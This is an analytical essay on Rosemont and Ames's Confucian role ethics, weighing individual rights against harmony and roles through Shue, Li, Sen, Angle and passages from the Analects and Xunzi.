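Some invented numbers make this clearer. Imagine ten neighbours on one block. An evening of cleaning costs the person who does it 30 points of effort, and makes the street 10 points better for each of the ten, including her. One of the neighbours, Maria, faces these results:

| | Nobody else cleans | The other nine clean |
|---|---|---|
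| Maria cleans | 10 − 30 = −20 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Maria stays at home | 0 | 90 |

Whatever the others do, Maria is 20 points better off at home. The same goes for all her neighbours, so they all stay at home and get nothing, although each could have had 70 points.

Now suppose Maria cares about a gain to any of her neighbours a quarter as much as about a gain to herself. Her evening's work gives the other nine 90 points between them, which she counts as 22.5. This outweighs her own loss of 20, so she cleans whether or not anyone joins her. Any weight above two-ninths would have the same effect.

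Maria still has all her rights. She can vote, worship as she likes and sue her landlord, and nobody may force her to clean. Her self-interest caused the bad outcome, and having rights doesn't make anyone self-interested. In 1991, Rosemont wrote that virtually all thinkers since Hobbes had added self-interest to the picture of the autonomous individual. Kant is a major exception, since he thought an action done purely out of self-interest had no moral worth. In his later paper, Rosemont granted that the picture does not strictly entail self-interest, though he thought most philosophers and nearly all economists had assumed it.

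Even quite selfish people could get the streets cleaned by taxing themselves to hire street cleaners. If Maria has to pay the tax anyway, staying at home no longer saves her the cost. An economist might object that voting for the tax is also a chore that each person would rather leave to others. But many people do vote, which is some evidence that they aren't as selfish as the argument requires.

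Rosemont suggested that families, friends and neighbours might reclaim the streets where autonomous individuals would not. He is probably right about a block where everyone knows everyone else. But if the players in the table were ten families instead of ten people, the numbers could stay the same. A father who spends the evening helping his son with homework is living his role well, but the street stays dirty. As a neighbour, he might go outside, but most people on a busy street in Manhattan are strangers to one another.

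Rosemont also predicted that the streets would keep deteriorating until some new, or very old, way of thinking caught on. Murders in New York fell by about 70 per cent between 1990 and 2000. Criminologists still disagree about the causes, but their proposed explanations don't include a revival of Confucian ethics.

### Two generations of rights

Lawyers and philosophers often divide human rights into two generations. First-generation rights are civil and political, such as freedom of speech and religion. Second-generation rights are social and economic, such as rights to education, work, health care and housing. The Universal Declaration lists them in Articles 22 to 27. Rosemont put property rights in the first generation because American courts treat them as basic civil rights.

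He claimed that he could respect all of someone's civil and political rights 99 per cent of the time simply by ignoring her. She has a right to speak, but he has no duty to listen. Schools and hospitals, on the other hand, "do not fall from the sky", so her right to them obliges him at least to pay more tax. From this contrast he built his main political argument:

1. If the autonomous individual comes first, nobody may limit a person's freedom except to stop him violating other people's rights.
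2. First-generation rights respect this limit, because people can honour them by leaving one another alone.
3. Second-generation rights go beyond it, because they oblige people to pay for what others need.
4. So those who put the autonomous individual first have no good answer to libertarians, who reject second-generation rights.
5. A just society secures second-generation rights.
6. So a just society cannot put the autonomous individual first.

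Libertarians believe that the state may protect people from force, theft and fraud, but may not tax some people for the benefit of others. Rosemont and Ames regard this position as a disaster for the poor. They argue that liberals, socialists and communitarians will never defeat it while they share its starting point.

Rosemont pointed out that he had the same right as the media owner Rupert Murdoch to buy a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, but would have had to sell his house to pay for it. He also cited American companies that closed factories that were still making a profit, then refused to sell them to the local towns or unions that wanted to keep them open. The courts took the companies' side because the factories were their property.

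The American philosopher Henry Shue had already attacked the contrast between the generations in *Basic Rights* (1980). A man who passes a woman on the street and leaves her alone respects her right not to be assaulted, but this gives her little protection against the next man. For that she needs police, courts and prisons, and somebody has to pay for them. A fair trial requires judges, and a free election requires people to count the votes.

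Shue argued that every basic right creates three kinds of duty: not to deprive people of what the right covers, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it. A man on the street can respect a woman's right to food as easily as her right to safety, by not stealing her shopping. Rosemont's contrast between free speech and health care looks sharp because he compared the least demanding duty attached to the first with the most demanding duty attached to the second. He cited Shue's book in 1991, but only in a list of opinions about which rights are most basic.

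A libertarian can set the costs aside and answer Shue that the police protect people from one another, whereas a person can go hungry without anyone having wronged him. That difference is real, but Shue also argued that nobody can fully enjoy any right while starving or in constant danger, so anyone who claims a right to something must accept rights to subsistence and physical security.

Rosemont makes almost the same point when he asks what free speech is worth to someone too sick to say anything. His question relies on the value of individual freedom to give a reason for health care. If this reasoning is good, as it seems to be, a believer in individual freedom does have an answer to the libertarian. Rosemont and Ames say that opponents can meet every such argument with an equally moral counter-argument, but the fact that opponents can reply doesn't show that their reply is equally good.

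*Against Individualism and Comparing the Philosophies of Rosemont and Sandel* (2016), a review article, argues that communitarians such as Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Rosemont calls individualists, respond to libertarians in much the same spirit as role ethicists.

Rosemont's own evidence also suggests that individualism does not explain the American failure to accept second-generation rights, which are economic, social and cultural. He noted that the United States was the only developed country that had not ratified the international covenant on these rights, and he cited a UNICEF comparison of child poverty that ranked it last among 24 nations. These facts reflect badly on the United States, but France did ratify the covenant, even though French revolutionaries wrote one of the declarations that Rosemont blamed for spreading individualism. If individualism made second-generation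 rights impossible to accept, France should have been unable to accept them too.

Rosemont thought that role-bearing persons could do better because they can start with second-generation (social and economic) rights and easily reach first-generation (civil and political) ones. People who want one another to flourish, he argued, will share food and schooling and will not want to silence one another. He asked why he would deny someone the chance to worship as she saw fit when he could see how much it sustained her.

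A father who wants his daughter to flourish and believes that her religion is ruining her life has a reason to keep her away from it. A right to worship would protect her even if he never changed his mind.

Role ethics also has difficulty explaining what we owe strangers. Rosemont gives the example of a single mother of two in the South Bronx who works for the minimum wage and for whom formal freedom is not enough. A rich man in Manhattan has no role in her life. Rosemont answered that we learn to care about other people's grandmothers by caring for our own. Many people do learn this way, but a public health service also needs money from people who don't.

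### A picture that makes itself true

Rosemont feared that the individualist's picture of human beings, though false, might become true because people believed it. Rosemont wrote that the more we think of ourselves as isolated profit-maximisers, the more we tend to become like that. His reasoning goes like this:

1. People tend to become what they believe themselves to be.
2. Western societies teach people that they are autonomous, self-interested individuals.
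3. So people in these societies become more self-interested and more isolated.
4. Self-interested and isolated people lead worse lives and treat one another worse.
5. So these societies should teach another picture.

In the introduction to their joint book, Rosemont and Ames add that the anxiety, alienation and violence of modern cities result directly from dysfunctional families and a failure to build real communities. They give no measurements to support this. People who move to a city for work may also live apart from their relatives first and only later think of themselves as individuals.

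The description of what Western societies teach also confuses teaching children that they have rights with teaching them to be selfish. A child who learns that she has rights normally learns that other children have them too, so she may not take their things or silence them. The idea that rational people look after themselves is a separate lesson, which she might learn in an economics class.

*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, 1993) found that economics students were more likely than other students to betray a partner in a game played for money. But selfish students may be more likely to choose economics in the first place, and the study was about teaching about self-interest, not about rights.

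A proper test would randomly assign school pupils to a course on human rights, the economics of self-interest, or the duties of family members and neighbours. Before the course and a year after it, researchers would measure how much each pupil gave to a common fund in a game like Maria's, and how often the pupil helped relatives and strangers. If Rosemont's view of rights was correct, the pupils who studied them should become less generous. If only the economics pupils became less generous, the cause would be the assumption of self-interest. Researchers would need to count help for strangers separately, because pupils who learned about family duties might help their relatives more and everyone else less.

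When Rosemont first made this complaint, he conceded in the same sentence that the individualist model had significantly advanced human dignity, especially in the Western democracies. He doesn't seem to have noticed how well this fits his own theory. If people become more like the picture they have of themselves, those who believe everyone has rights may come to treat one another with more respect.

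### Rosemont's doubts

Rosemont never claimed to have a finished replacement for rights. At the end of the 1991 essay, he asked whether there could be an ethical or political theory without autonomous individuals, choice, freedom, rights or abstract principles, and whether such a theory could be free of conflict. He said he didn't know. He compared himself to an astronomer before Copernicus, who could not seriously doubt that the sun went round the earth until somebody worked out an alternative.

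Rosemont's later writing is more confident, but he and Ames still allow that some or all of their beliefs about individualism may be wrong. They encourage colleagues who think an individualist theory can secure social justice to keep developing one. According to *Against Individualism and Comparing the Philosophies of Rosemont and Sandel*, Rosemont also admitted he might be "unfair" to individualism.

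Rosemont did not want governments to abolish civil and political rights. In his paper on human rights, he called them very important and said he admired the organisations that police violations of them. He also thought that people need freedom to live their roles well, because someone who is heavily constrained cannot respond to others as she should.

Rosemont and Ames make the most candid of these concessions in a footnote to an essay on family reverence. They say they feel comfortable criticising Western moral and political theories because they have benefited from them all their lives. They add that philosophers in countries that have yet to benefit might not want to criticise these theories.

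## Harmony in place of choice

Rosemont and Ames don't want to judge a society by how freely its members can choose, so they need another standard. The Confucian tradition offers harmony (*he*, 和). The early Chinese texts that explain the word treat some argument as part of harmony, whereas in everyday English a harmonious family or office is one in which nobody argues.

### Soup and water

The *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle probably from the fourth century BCE, tells the standard story under the year 522 BCE, the twentieth year of Duke Zhao of Lu. The duke of Qi, a neighbouring state, remarks that only his courtier Liangqiu Ju is in harmony with him. In the translation that Frog in Well's *Like mixing water with water* (2009) uses, the duke's minister Yan Ying objects that Ju "conforms" (*tong*, 同) with the duke, and asks how Ju can then be harmonious.

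The duke asks whether there is a difference, and Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup. A cook boils fish and meat with salt, plums and other seasonings. In the version quoted in Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013), the cook makes up for whatever is lacking and reduces whatever is too strong. A minister should do the same for his ruler. If the duke approves a flawed plan, the minister points out the flaw so that the duke can correct it, and if the duke rejects a plan that has some merit, the minister points out the merit. Ju says yes whenever the duke does, which Yan Ying compares to seasoning water with water and making something nobody would want to eat.

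Confucius makes the same contrast in *Analects* 13.23, where the cultivated person seeks harmony rather than sameness and the petty person does the reverse.

The soup analogy shows that harmony needs different ingredients and someone to adjust them to one another. It is less helpful in explaining whom the harmony is for. A cook judges a soup by its taste, and the ingredients don't benefit from being in it. A standard for judging a society has to give more weight to how its members fare.

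### What Li adds to the soup

The fullest modern account is Chenyang Li's *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014). Li defines harmony as an active process that brings different elements into a "mutually balancing, cooperatively enhancing, and often commonly benefiting relationship". Thaddeus Metz (2016), in *Confucian Harmony from an African Perspective*, explains that harmony requires different parties to bring out the best in each other and make something new together, rather than merely coexist.

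Imagine two sisters who run a restaurant. One is careful with money and stops the other, who keeps inventing dishes, from bankrupting them. The new dishes keep the menu from going stale. Each sister does better work than she would alone, and they both earn a living.

The sisters can be in harmony without agreeing, and may well argue about every new dish. If the inventive sister cooked whatever the careful one told her to, they would have obedience, and the restaurant would lose what she adds. If they divided the kitchen and stopped speaking, they would have peace but little harmony. Li also denies that harmony means fitting into an order fixed in advance, because people often have to work out a new arrangement.

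A review of Li's *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example that separates harmony from agreement even more clearly. A busy cardiologist comes home at eight every evening and cooks dinner while her husband watches television. Both have always believed that housework is a woman's job. One night she collapses from exhaustion, and he sees that he has been neglecting her and takes over nearly all the housework. The reviewer says the family then became more harmonious. It was therefore less harmonious before, even though the couple had agreed about the housework and had not quarrelled over it.

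Harmony comes in degrees. The reviewer also describes two roommates who both want the living room every evening, one for research and one for television. A rota is more harmonious than either giving in completely. But by Li's definition it must still have a fairly low degree of harmony, since it only limits how much each gets in the other's way.

Li's reason for valuing harmony is weaker than his definition. He takes music as the model and bases the value of all harmony on beauty. The reviewer finds this odd, because the roommates have better reasons to cooperate than the beauty of their cooperation. Basing harmony's value on beauty also brings back the problem of the fish, since a society might look beautiful to an observer while some of its members fare badly. The natural alternative is that harmonious relationships are good for the people in them. Metz reads Confucian harmony more or less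 this way, but Li's word "often" still allows harmony that doesn't benefit everyone.

Ames puts roles at the centre of Confucian ethics, whereas Li treats harmony as the central value and derives the other values from it. If Li is right, the sisters, the roommates or a married couple may change their roles whenever the old ones stop them from improving each other's lives.

### Two ways to judge a society

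The economist Amartya Sen has given the best-known modern version of the rival standard. He judges a society by people's capabilities, meaning the kinds of life that each person is really able to lead and has reason to value. His standard covers what people could do as well as what they actually do, while harmony is a matter of how they live with one another.

In two imaginary towns, every shopkeeper's daughter takes over the family shop and gets on well with her parents. In one town she could have become a nurse or moved away, but in the other the law forbids both. Sen would prefer the first town. If family life is equally good in both, it is hard to see why someone who valued only harmony would prefer either.

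Suppose two other towns have the same laws, jobs and incomes, but in the first people look after sick neighbours, while in the second neighbours deal with each other mostly through lawsuits. Their residents may have nearly the same options, but the first town is much more harmonious, and most people would rather live there. Each standard therefore measures something important that the other can leave out.

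The two standards also lead to different conclusions within a family. Hui is an astronomer in Taiwan, and an observatory in Chile has offered her a three-year job. Her widowed father has Parkinson's disease and needs help every evening. Her brother lives twenty minutes away but has so far left the work to her.

| What happens | Judged by options | Judged by harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Her father orders her to stay and she obeys | Failure | Failure |
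| She goes and nobody arranges his care | Success for her, failure for him | Failure |
| She could go, but stays and resents it | Success | Failure |
| She goes, her brother takes over the evenings, and she comes home twice a year | Success | Success |
| Nobody ever thinks that she might go, and everyone is content | Failure | Apparently success |

Judging by options means considering Hui's father as well as Hui, since he too loses options if he can no longer live at home. A liberal may also hope that Hui remains on good terms with him, but will not call it a failure of their society if she stays and resents it.

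The philosopher Ruiping Fan reads Confucianism as holding that families should make decisions like Hui's together and reach an agreement. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, objects that this contradicts the ideal of harmony, which requires people to have different moral personalities and to cooperate peacefully, but not to agree. On Kwan's reading, Hui may leave for Chile while her father still thinks she should stay, provided they work out how to look after him.

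The case in the last row is the hardest for a defender of harmony to answer. He could say that the family resembles water seasoned with water, because Hui's ambition never became part of their life together. That is a good answer if she had the ambition and kept it to herself, but her upbringing may have prevented her from ever forming it. Harmony adjusts the differences people already have, while Sen's standard also considers the lives they might have wanted if somebody had shown them the possibility.

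Governments can often serve both standards at once. If the state paid for a nurse to visit in the evenings, Hui would have more options and would probably have an easier time with her father. The standards conflict when money is short. One minister might spend it on scholarships for study abroad, and another on flats near people's parents.

### Whether Confucians leave any room for choice

Fingarette gave the most famous argument that choice plays no important part in the *Analects*. In *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972), he called Confucius's path "a way without a crossroads". Confucius constantly describes good conduct as following a way (*dao*), but he never mentions a crossroads, which seems the obvious image for a choice. A traveller on this way can get lost or give up, but he doesn't choose between two roads that are both really open to him. Fingarette concluded that the moral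 task for Confucius was to learn to recognise the one right way and become strong enough to walk it.

Arguing from a missing image is weak for much the same reason as arguing from a missing word. The *Analects* shows Confucius making choices, whatever images he uses. Rebels twice invite him to join them, and he is inclined to accept until his disciple Zilu protests (17.5 and 17.7). He leaves the state of Lu after its chief minister accepts a gift of female musicians and holds no court for three days (18.4). Fingarette could reply that Confucius was only trying to find the right path, but that can still involve choice. A doctor still makes a choice between two treatments when she believes that one is better for the patient.

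Fingarette is more convincing about a more radical kind of choice, in which someone decides what counts as good. Nobody in the *Analects* decides for himself that respect for parents is worth having. Chi-Keung Chan, in *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, defends Fingarette's central insight that people act ethically mainly through shared patterns of ritual rather than private deliberation. Fingarette's example was a handshake, in which two people move together without either giving orders or making a plan.

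Much of Hui's life with her father probably goes like this, from the way she helps him at dinner to their visits to her mother's grave. But no ritual settles whether she should take the job. The closest thing to a rule is *Analects* 4.19, where Confucius says you should not travel far while your parents are alive, and should have a definite destination if you do. The second half allows for exceptions, and Hui has to judge whether the observatory is one.

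*Analects* 9.26 gives her judgment some protection. Confucius says that an army can lose its commander, but nobody can take away the will (*zhi*, 志) of even a common person. This fits badly with the idea that people are nothing apart from their roles. However, the *zhi* in this passage is a settled commitment rather than a power to pick among alternatives. A prisoner who refuses to betray his friends keeps his will even though he has hardly any options.

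Rosemont's idea of freedom as an achievement also does not depend on having options. According to the review of *Against Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he saw achieving it as a spiritual practice that begins in the family, and contrasted it with freedom in a "stative" sense. In the stative sense, Hui is free today because nobody will stop her from boarding the plane. She needs that kind of freedom first, because if her father locked up her passport, it would not comfort her that she could still learn to want to stay.

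In *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism* (2002), the political theorist Joseph Chan finds a kind of moral autonomy in the Confucians. A person has it if she accepts the demands of morality willingly and thinks for herself about what they require. Confucius does this in *Analects* 9.3, where he considers two changes in ritual. He accepts the new silk caps because they are cheaper than the traditional linen ones. But he still bows before climbing the steps to the hall, although most people now bow at the top, because he thinks the new custom is arrogant.

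Personal autonomy, which matters more to liberals, means shaping one's own life by choosing among a good range of options. People can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A farmer in a remote village may think hard about his duties and accept them gladly, though farming was the only life open to him. A rich man may choose among twenty careers and never think about his duties.

Moral autonomy gives a government some reason to leave people alone, because nobody can be forced to accept a duty willingly. It gives much less reason to preserve people's options. If officials closed every observatory, Hui could still care for her father willingly and thoughtfully. Chan therefore concludes that personal autonomy supports civil liberties more strongly, and he recommends that modern Confucians revise their ethics from within to include it.

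Confucian ethics thus still requires people to choose well. The classical texts don't suggest that having more options is good in itself, so a Confucian who wants to claim this has to add the idea, as Chan does.

### "Harmonised"

Governments have used harmony to defend themselves against demands for liberty. In the 1990s, officials in Singapore promoted a theory of "Asian values". According to Daniel Bell's summary, quoted in ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, they argued that Asians care especially about family and social harmony, so Westerners should hesitate before pressing human rights and democracy on them. That claim about Asians is hard to test. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program reports that peace, calmness and balance did not rank notably higher in East Asian countries than elsewhere, but those are mostly states of mind, and the officials were talking about relations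 between people.

Chinese President Hu Jintao made the "harmonious society" a national slogan in the mid-2000s. The ruling party's definition covers democracy, justice, honesty, vitality, stability and harmony between humans and nature, according to AFP's *China releases 'social harmony index'* (2014). Hu extended the idea to foreign policy in September 2005, when he called for a "harmonious world" at a United Nations summit. In *Building a 'Harmonious World'*, Zou traces the phrase from that speech into a government white paper and the 2011–2015 five-year plan.

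Chinese internet users soon gave the word "harmony" another meaning. When censors deleted a post, users said it had been "harmonised". The Mandarin for "river crab" sounds almost the same as the word for "harmony", so people also posted pictures of crabs to mock the censors.

Li wants to rescue the word from this kind of use. *Tension and harmony* (2017), a comment on his book, says that he challenges the assumption, common in both East and West, that harmony is either static conformity or well-disguised conflict. His definition supplies a simple argument against the censors:

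1. Harmony requires different elements to adjust to and improve one another.
2. A censor who deletes a critic's post removes a difference instead of adjusting to it.
3. So deleting the post does not create harmony.

This argument works well against a government that wants everyone to say the same thing, but a cleverer official would dispute the second premise. He could say that he is doing what Yan Ying's cook does when he reduces whatever is too strong. He could add that a soup needs many ingredients, but some things don't belong in it at all, and the post was one of them. This defense is reasonable for removing bomb-making instructions but not for removing a complaint about a corrupt mayor. Officials would use it in both cases, though, and the definition of harmony doesn't settle who should decide when it applies.

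Yan Ying's own speech only partly helps the critic, because it describes a ruler and his ministers adjusting to each other. Ordinary people appear as beneficiaries of good government, which leaves them with no desire to quarrel. An official could quote the passage to defend frank advice at court and still delete what the public writes.

The definition therefore excludes flattery and forced uniformity, however peaceful they look. In disputed cases, a critic can use it to condemn a censor but not to stop him. Confucians who want to stop him have to add something, such as a duty to object to a ruler's mistakes or legal rights to fall back on. The story begins with a duke who sincerely mistakes one man's agreement with him for harmony, which shows why a ruler's word that harmony exists isn't enough.

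Liberals have had similar trouble with the word "freedom", since governments and companies have done plenty of harm in its name. But an outsider can usually check whether people have the options they are said to have, for example by trying to start a newspaper or asking for a passport. Harmony is harder to check from outside, because a town may be quiet out of contentment or fear.

In *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020), the philosopher David Wong looks for ways that harmony and freedom can support each other, while recognising that they may always come into conflict. He compares the Confucian ideal with the policy of the Indian king Asoka, who promoted religious pluralism in the third century BCE. In his edicts, Asoka asked people to honour one another's sects and to be restrained in praising their own. His subjects could live together without first agreeing about religion. This is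 closer to what a modern country needs than harmony modelled on a soup that one cook seasons for one duke.

### Measuring harmony across countries

Bell and Mo (2014), in *Harmony in the World 2013*, tried to measure how harmonious countries are. They complained that the usual rankings of countries by freedom, wealth or happiness neglect rich and varied social relations. Their Harmony Index covers four types of relations, including family relations and people's treatment of the environment. For each type, they tried to measure both peaceful order and respect for diversity, then combined the results into an overall score for each country.

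Bell and Mo found reliable and comparable data for 27 countries. Small and relatively wealthy countries tended to score best. National income per person and the extent of democracy mattered less than in other leading indices, and population mattered more than either. Bell and Mo also built a second index with fewer measures of family well-being, which let them include more countries. From a chart of 43 countries, they concluded that a country can score high without much wealth or democracy.

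A role ethicist would expect the effect of population, since roles connect people who know each other. But even Denmark has about six million inhabitants, nearly all of them strangers to one another. Small, rich countries also do well in rankings unrelated to Confucianism. In *Successful societies*, Kenworthy (2026) ranks 21 rich democracies on twelve indicators of well-being and puts Switzerland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands at the top, all with fewer than 20 million people. Whatever helps small countries may therefore have little to do with harmony in particular. The main index also covers only 27 countries, so a few additions could change the pattern.

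Peaceful order and respect for diversity capture only part of Li's definition. The two sisters who divided their kitchen and stopped speaking would score quite well on both. Researchers building such an index also have to decide how far order can make up for a lack of diversity. Suppose one country scores 9 out of 10 for order and 1 for diversity, because its police silence everyone who complains, and another scores 5 for each. Both average 5. If researchers instead take the square root of the two scores' product, the first country gets 3 and the second still gets 5. Yan Ying, who compared harmony to a soup, would surely choose the second method, because adding water to a soup doesn't make up for missing salt.

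The finding about democracy calls for particular caution. An index that gives little weight to civil liberties will show a weak link with democracy whether or not democracy helps people live in harmony. The chart of 43 countries also comes from the version of the index with fewer family measures, although Confucians believe that harmony begins in the family.

Other researchers have tried to measure harmony within China. The rural index that AFP reported came from a centre at Central China Normal University, which used six criteria related to the party's definition and gave the countryside 59.2526 points out of 100. The four decimal places suggest more precision than anyone could have about honesty or vitality. Ip (2014), in *Harmony as Happiness*, instead used surveys that asked people in Hong Kong and mainland China how harmonious they found their society. Surveys at least include the views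 of the people concerned, but a villager who fears local officials may tell an interviewer that all is well. Surveys of harmony are therefore reliable only where people can safely say that their society lacks it.

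## What a role requires and what corrects a bad one

The ideal of harmony gives someone who wants more of it in her family or at work little specific guidance on what to do. Ames and Rosemont claim that the norms she needs come from her roles.

Suppose Nora has just started teaching a class of nine-year-olds. On Rosemont and Ames's account, her connection with the children is a fact, and her role as their teacher specifies what kind of connection it is. The role also carries a standard, since teachers can be good or bad. She learns the details of that standard from models, such as an experienced colleague, and from *li*. In a school, *li* are the shared forms of school life, such as how to greet a class or correct a child without embarrassing him.

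Rosemont and Ames rely on imagination for situations that no model covers. Nora should picture everything she might do before choosing what will best help her relationships grow. They call this growth "the very substance of morality".

Roles settle who should act, which general principles leave open. The principle that adults should help children who can't read doesn't specify who should help a particular boy on a particular Monday. Nora's role makes helping him her responsibility, so his parents know whom to ask.

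### Why be a good teacher?

Calling someone a "teacher" already implies a standard. It is a bare fact that an adult spends her mornings in a room with thirty children, but when people call her their teacher, they expect her to help the children learn. Deriving a standard from a role therefore doesn't conflict with Hume's view, which Rosemont himself had relied on, that facts alone never tell us what we ought to do.

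A harder problem is that Nora may know what a good teacher does and still ask why she should be one. A good pickpocket has nimble fingers and knows how to distract his victims, and he probably learned both from a model, but that doesn't mean he ought to pick pockets.

Rosemont and Ames can answer that picking pockets is not a role in their sense. They say that a good teacher and a good student can only emerge together, whereas a pickpocket does well at his victim's expense. This excludes the pickpocket for the right reason, which is that his victims suffer, but anyone can see that without consulting the standards of his trade.

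Family roles raise the problem in another form, because a daughter never agreed to be one and can't resign. Confucius's reply to Zaiwo about mourning suggests that she owes her parents gratitude for their care. Gratitude explains much of what she owes them, but it doesn't require a role, since she would also owe it to a stranger who pulled her out of a river.

### Stan thinks he is a good father

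Stephen Angle, an American philosopher who works on Confucianism, develops this problem in *Role Ethics and Criticism*. He begins with a deliberately crude theory, simple role ethics, on which people should do what others in the same role do. If most parents are bad, a new father who follows this rule will become a bad parent too. A defender might say that societies full of bad parents eventually die out, but Angle replies that patriarchy has lasted a very long time.

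Angle doesn't think that Ames and Rosemont hold this crude theory. Ames praises conduct for being "vibrant", "productive" or "efficacious", and by "efficacious" he means doing some good for each of the values at stake. Angle objects that such standards may not come from roles at all.

Angle's example is a man called Stan, who bullies his family, cheats on his wife, flatters his bosses, ignores neighbours who need help and knows nothing about suffering further away. Stan still considers himself a good father because he earns a good salary, and a good neighbour because he leaves people alone. If someone tells him that his way of living these roles produces little growth or harmony, he can reply that he isn't interested in either and only wants to go on being a good father. Angle concludes that Ames and Rosemont have either misdescribed their theory or made it incoherent.

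Ames holds that the standards for judging conduct lie within roles, in the quality of the relationships and ultimately in growth in the role itself. One philosopher who replied to Angle defended this view with a comparison to music. When a conductor tells musicians to play with more energy, she wants more of something that good playing already contains. Likewise, telling Stan to listen to his children is asking him to be more of a father.

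This is a good answer to Stan, whose family could explain to him what he is missing. It works less well when the role itself is at fault. A bride might move in with her husband's parents and learn to anticipate everything her mother-in-law wants. After ten years she is much better at it and the two women have become fond of each other, so she has grown in her role and the relationship has grown too. But she wanted to study, and in all that time she has needed permission to leave the house. Ames could rightly say that real growth would include her own abilities, but that means judging the role by how well it serves the person in it.

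In another reply to Angle, a philosopher said he had learned to value cooperation by sitting on university committees, and hadn't joined them because he already believed in it. Angle agreed that people learn the value of interdependence through roles, but pointed out that they can then use it to judge whether someone is a good committee member. Learning a value through roles doesn't make the value depend on them, just as learning to add by counting on fingers doesn't make arithmetic depend on fingers.

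The source claim therefore combines three claims, and two of them survive Angle's objection. Most people learn ethical norms through their roles, and roles turn general duties into particular ones, as Nora's role does for the boy who can't read. The third claim, that roles ultimately justify every norm, does not survive, because some roles are bad and we need a reason for saying so.

### Virtues or roles

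Many scholars think the early Confucians had such a reason in their account of virtue. Tim Connolly's survey *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* describes two readings of that account. On the virtue reading, *ren* is a good quality of character that makes someone a better ruler, teacher and friend. Roles matter because people develop and exercise virtues in them, but character is more basic. On the role reading, the qualities that count as virtues may vary a great deal with the role. Rosemont held that to call someone virtuous is to say how she will act in a given role, not to describe an inner self.

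The texts offer some evidence for both sides. The *Analects* mentions *ren* more than a hundred times. In one passage, Confucius says that a cultivated person who went to live among the Nine Yi tribes would transform them rather than be transformed by them, which suggests that he would keep his character after leaving his old relationships. On the other side, Chen Lai, a historian of Chinese philosophy, points out that an early Chinese expression for virtuous conduct appears in the *Analects*, the *Mencius* and the *Xunzi*, while the corresponding expression for virtuous character appears in none of them. This is suggestive, but it is another argument that relies on the absence of a word.

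Stan's case favours the virtue reading. A role ethicist can list his failures as a husband, father, employee and neighbour. Someone who believes in character can also explain all four failures by his inattention to what other people need. It would be surprising if four separate relationships had gone wrong in the same way by chance.

In *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, Angle notes that Ames himself describes virtue as a kind of "virtuosity", and suggests that role ethics and virtue ethics may be two species of one genus. Some respondents, including a former student of Ames, resisted this partly because they worried that textbook writers would have little reason to give Confucianism its own chapter if it became one more variety of virtue ethics. Angle worried instead that if Confucians claimed a separate category, they and other philosophers would stop learning from each other. Both worries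 are strategic, so neither helps settle which interpretation is correct.

A better objection to Angle is that no one can be a virtuoso in general. A virtuoso has to play the violin or some other instrument, and on this view people can be excellent only in particular roles. Connolly suggests a middle position along these lines, that we can't define a virtue such as honesty without saying whose honesty it is. An honest doctor tells a patient that the lump looks dangerous, but a neighbour who overheard this on a telephone call could say nothing and still be perfectly honest.

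This position seems to fit the texts better than either extreme, but a list of virtues can be as corrupt as a list of roles. For centuries, moralists in China and Europe counted obedience among the virtues of a wife. A virtue ethicist who wants to remove it has to say what virtues are for. Angle mentions two possible answers: they help people flourish, or they make us responsive to how much we depend on one another.

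### Making fathers into fathers

The early Confucians had their own methods for dealing with people who lived their roles badly, including the rectification of names (*zhengming*). In *Analects* 12.11, Duke Jing of Qi asks Confucius about government. Confucius answers in eight characters, which literally read "ruler ruler, minister minister, father father, son son". As Connolly quotes it, he wants the lord to be "a true lord", and likewise the minister, father and son. The duke warmly approves, and adds that otherwise he might not get to eat even when there was plenty of grain.

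*Analects* 13.3 explains why names matter. The disciple Zilu asks Confucius what he would do first if he governed the state of Wei. Confucius says he would put names right, which Zilu thinks absurd. Confucius replies that if names are wrong, speech doesn't fit the facts, and then nobody can get things done. Ritual and music decline, punishments miss the guilty, and the people finally "cannot make a move", in the translation Pan gives students in *Your Honor, I am Innocent*. Traditional commentators connect the passage with a quarrel in Wei, whose ruler was keeping his father out of the country to hold on to the throne.

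Denying someone the name of his role can be a strong form of criticism. Mencius did this to the last king of the Shang dynasty, whose subjects had overthrown and killed him. When asked whether a subject may kill his ruler, Mencius said that a man who mutilates humaneness and righteousness is a mere fellow, so the rebels had not killed a ruler (1B8). The same reasoning should apply to a father who starves his children, but Mencius never says that a wicked father stops being a father.

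Rectifying names compares a person's conduct with the standard for his role, but it can't show that the standard is wrong. If everyone understands a wife to be a woman who obeys her husband, rectifying the name "wife" will produce more obedience. Critics of a role have to argue about what its name should mean, and they need reasons from outside its accepted meaning to do so.

### Objecting to parents and rulers

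The other method was remonstrance, the duty to object when a parent, ruler or friend does wrong. In the fifteenth chapter of the *Classic of Family Reverence*, Zengzi asks Confucius whether a son who obeys his father's orders is filial. Confucius indignantly replies that a father whose son will object does not "sink into the gulf of unrighteous deeds" (translation from Chinese Text Project, *Filial piety in relation to reproof*). A son must therefore object to unrighteous conduct, and mere obedience can't be filial piety.

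The *Xunzi* has a livelier version in its chapter *Zi Dao*, which the Chinese Text Project prints in Chinese and English. Duke Ai of Lu asks three times whether obeying a father makes a son filial and obeying a ruler makes a minister loyal. Confucius doesn't answer, but outside he puts the question to his disciple Zigong, who says that of course it does. Confucius calls him a petty man. He says that a large state with four ministers who argue with the ruler will keep its borders, and a noble house with two will keep its ancestral temple. He concludes that filial piety and loyalty both require people to examine what they are following.

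The same chapter gives three cases in which a son should disobey: when obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them or make him behave like an animal. It also contains the famous maxim that one should follow the Way rather than the ruler, and righteousness (*yi*, 義) rather than the father. This is difficult for anyone who thinks roles are the ultimate source of norms. A role ethicist can say that disobedience is part of the son's role, and that *yi* means whatever is appropriate in the situation. But the son still needs to know that his father's order is inappropriate, and according to the chapter, he should not rely on his father's judgment about that.

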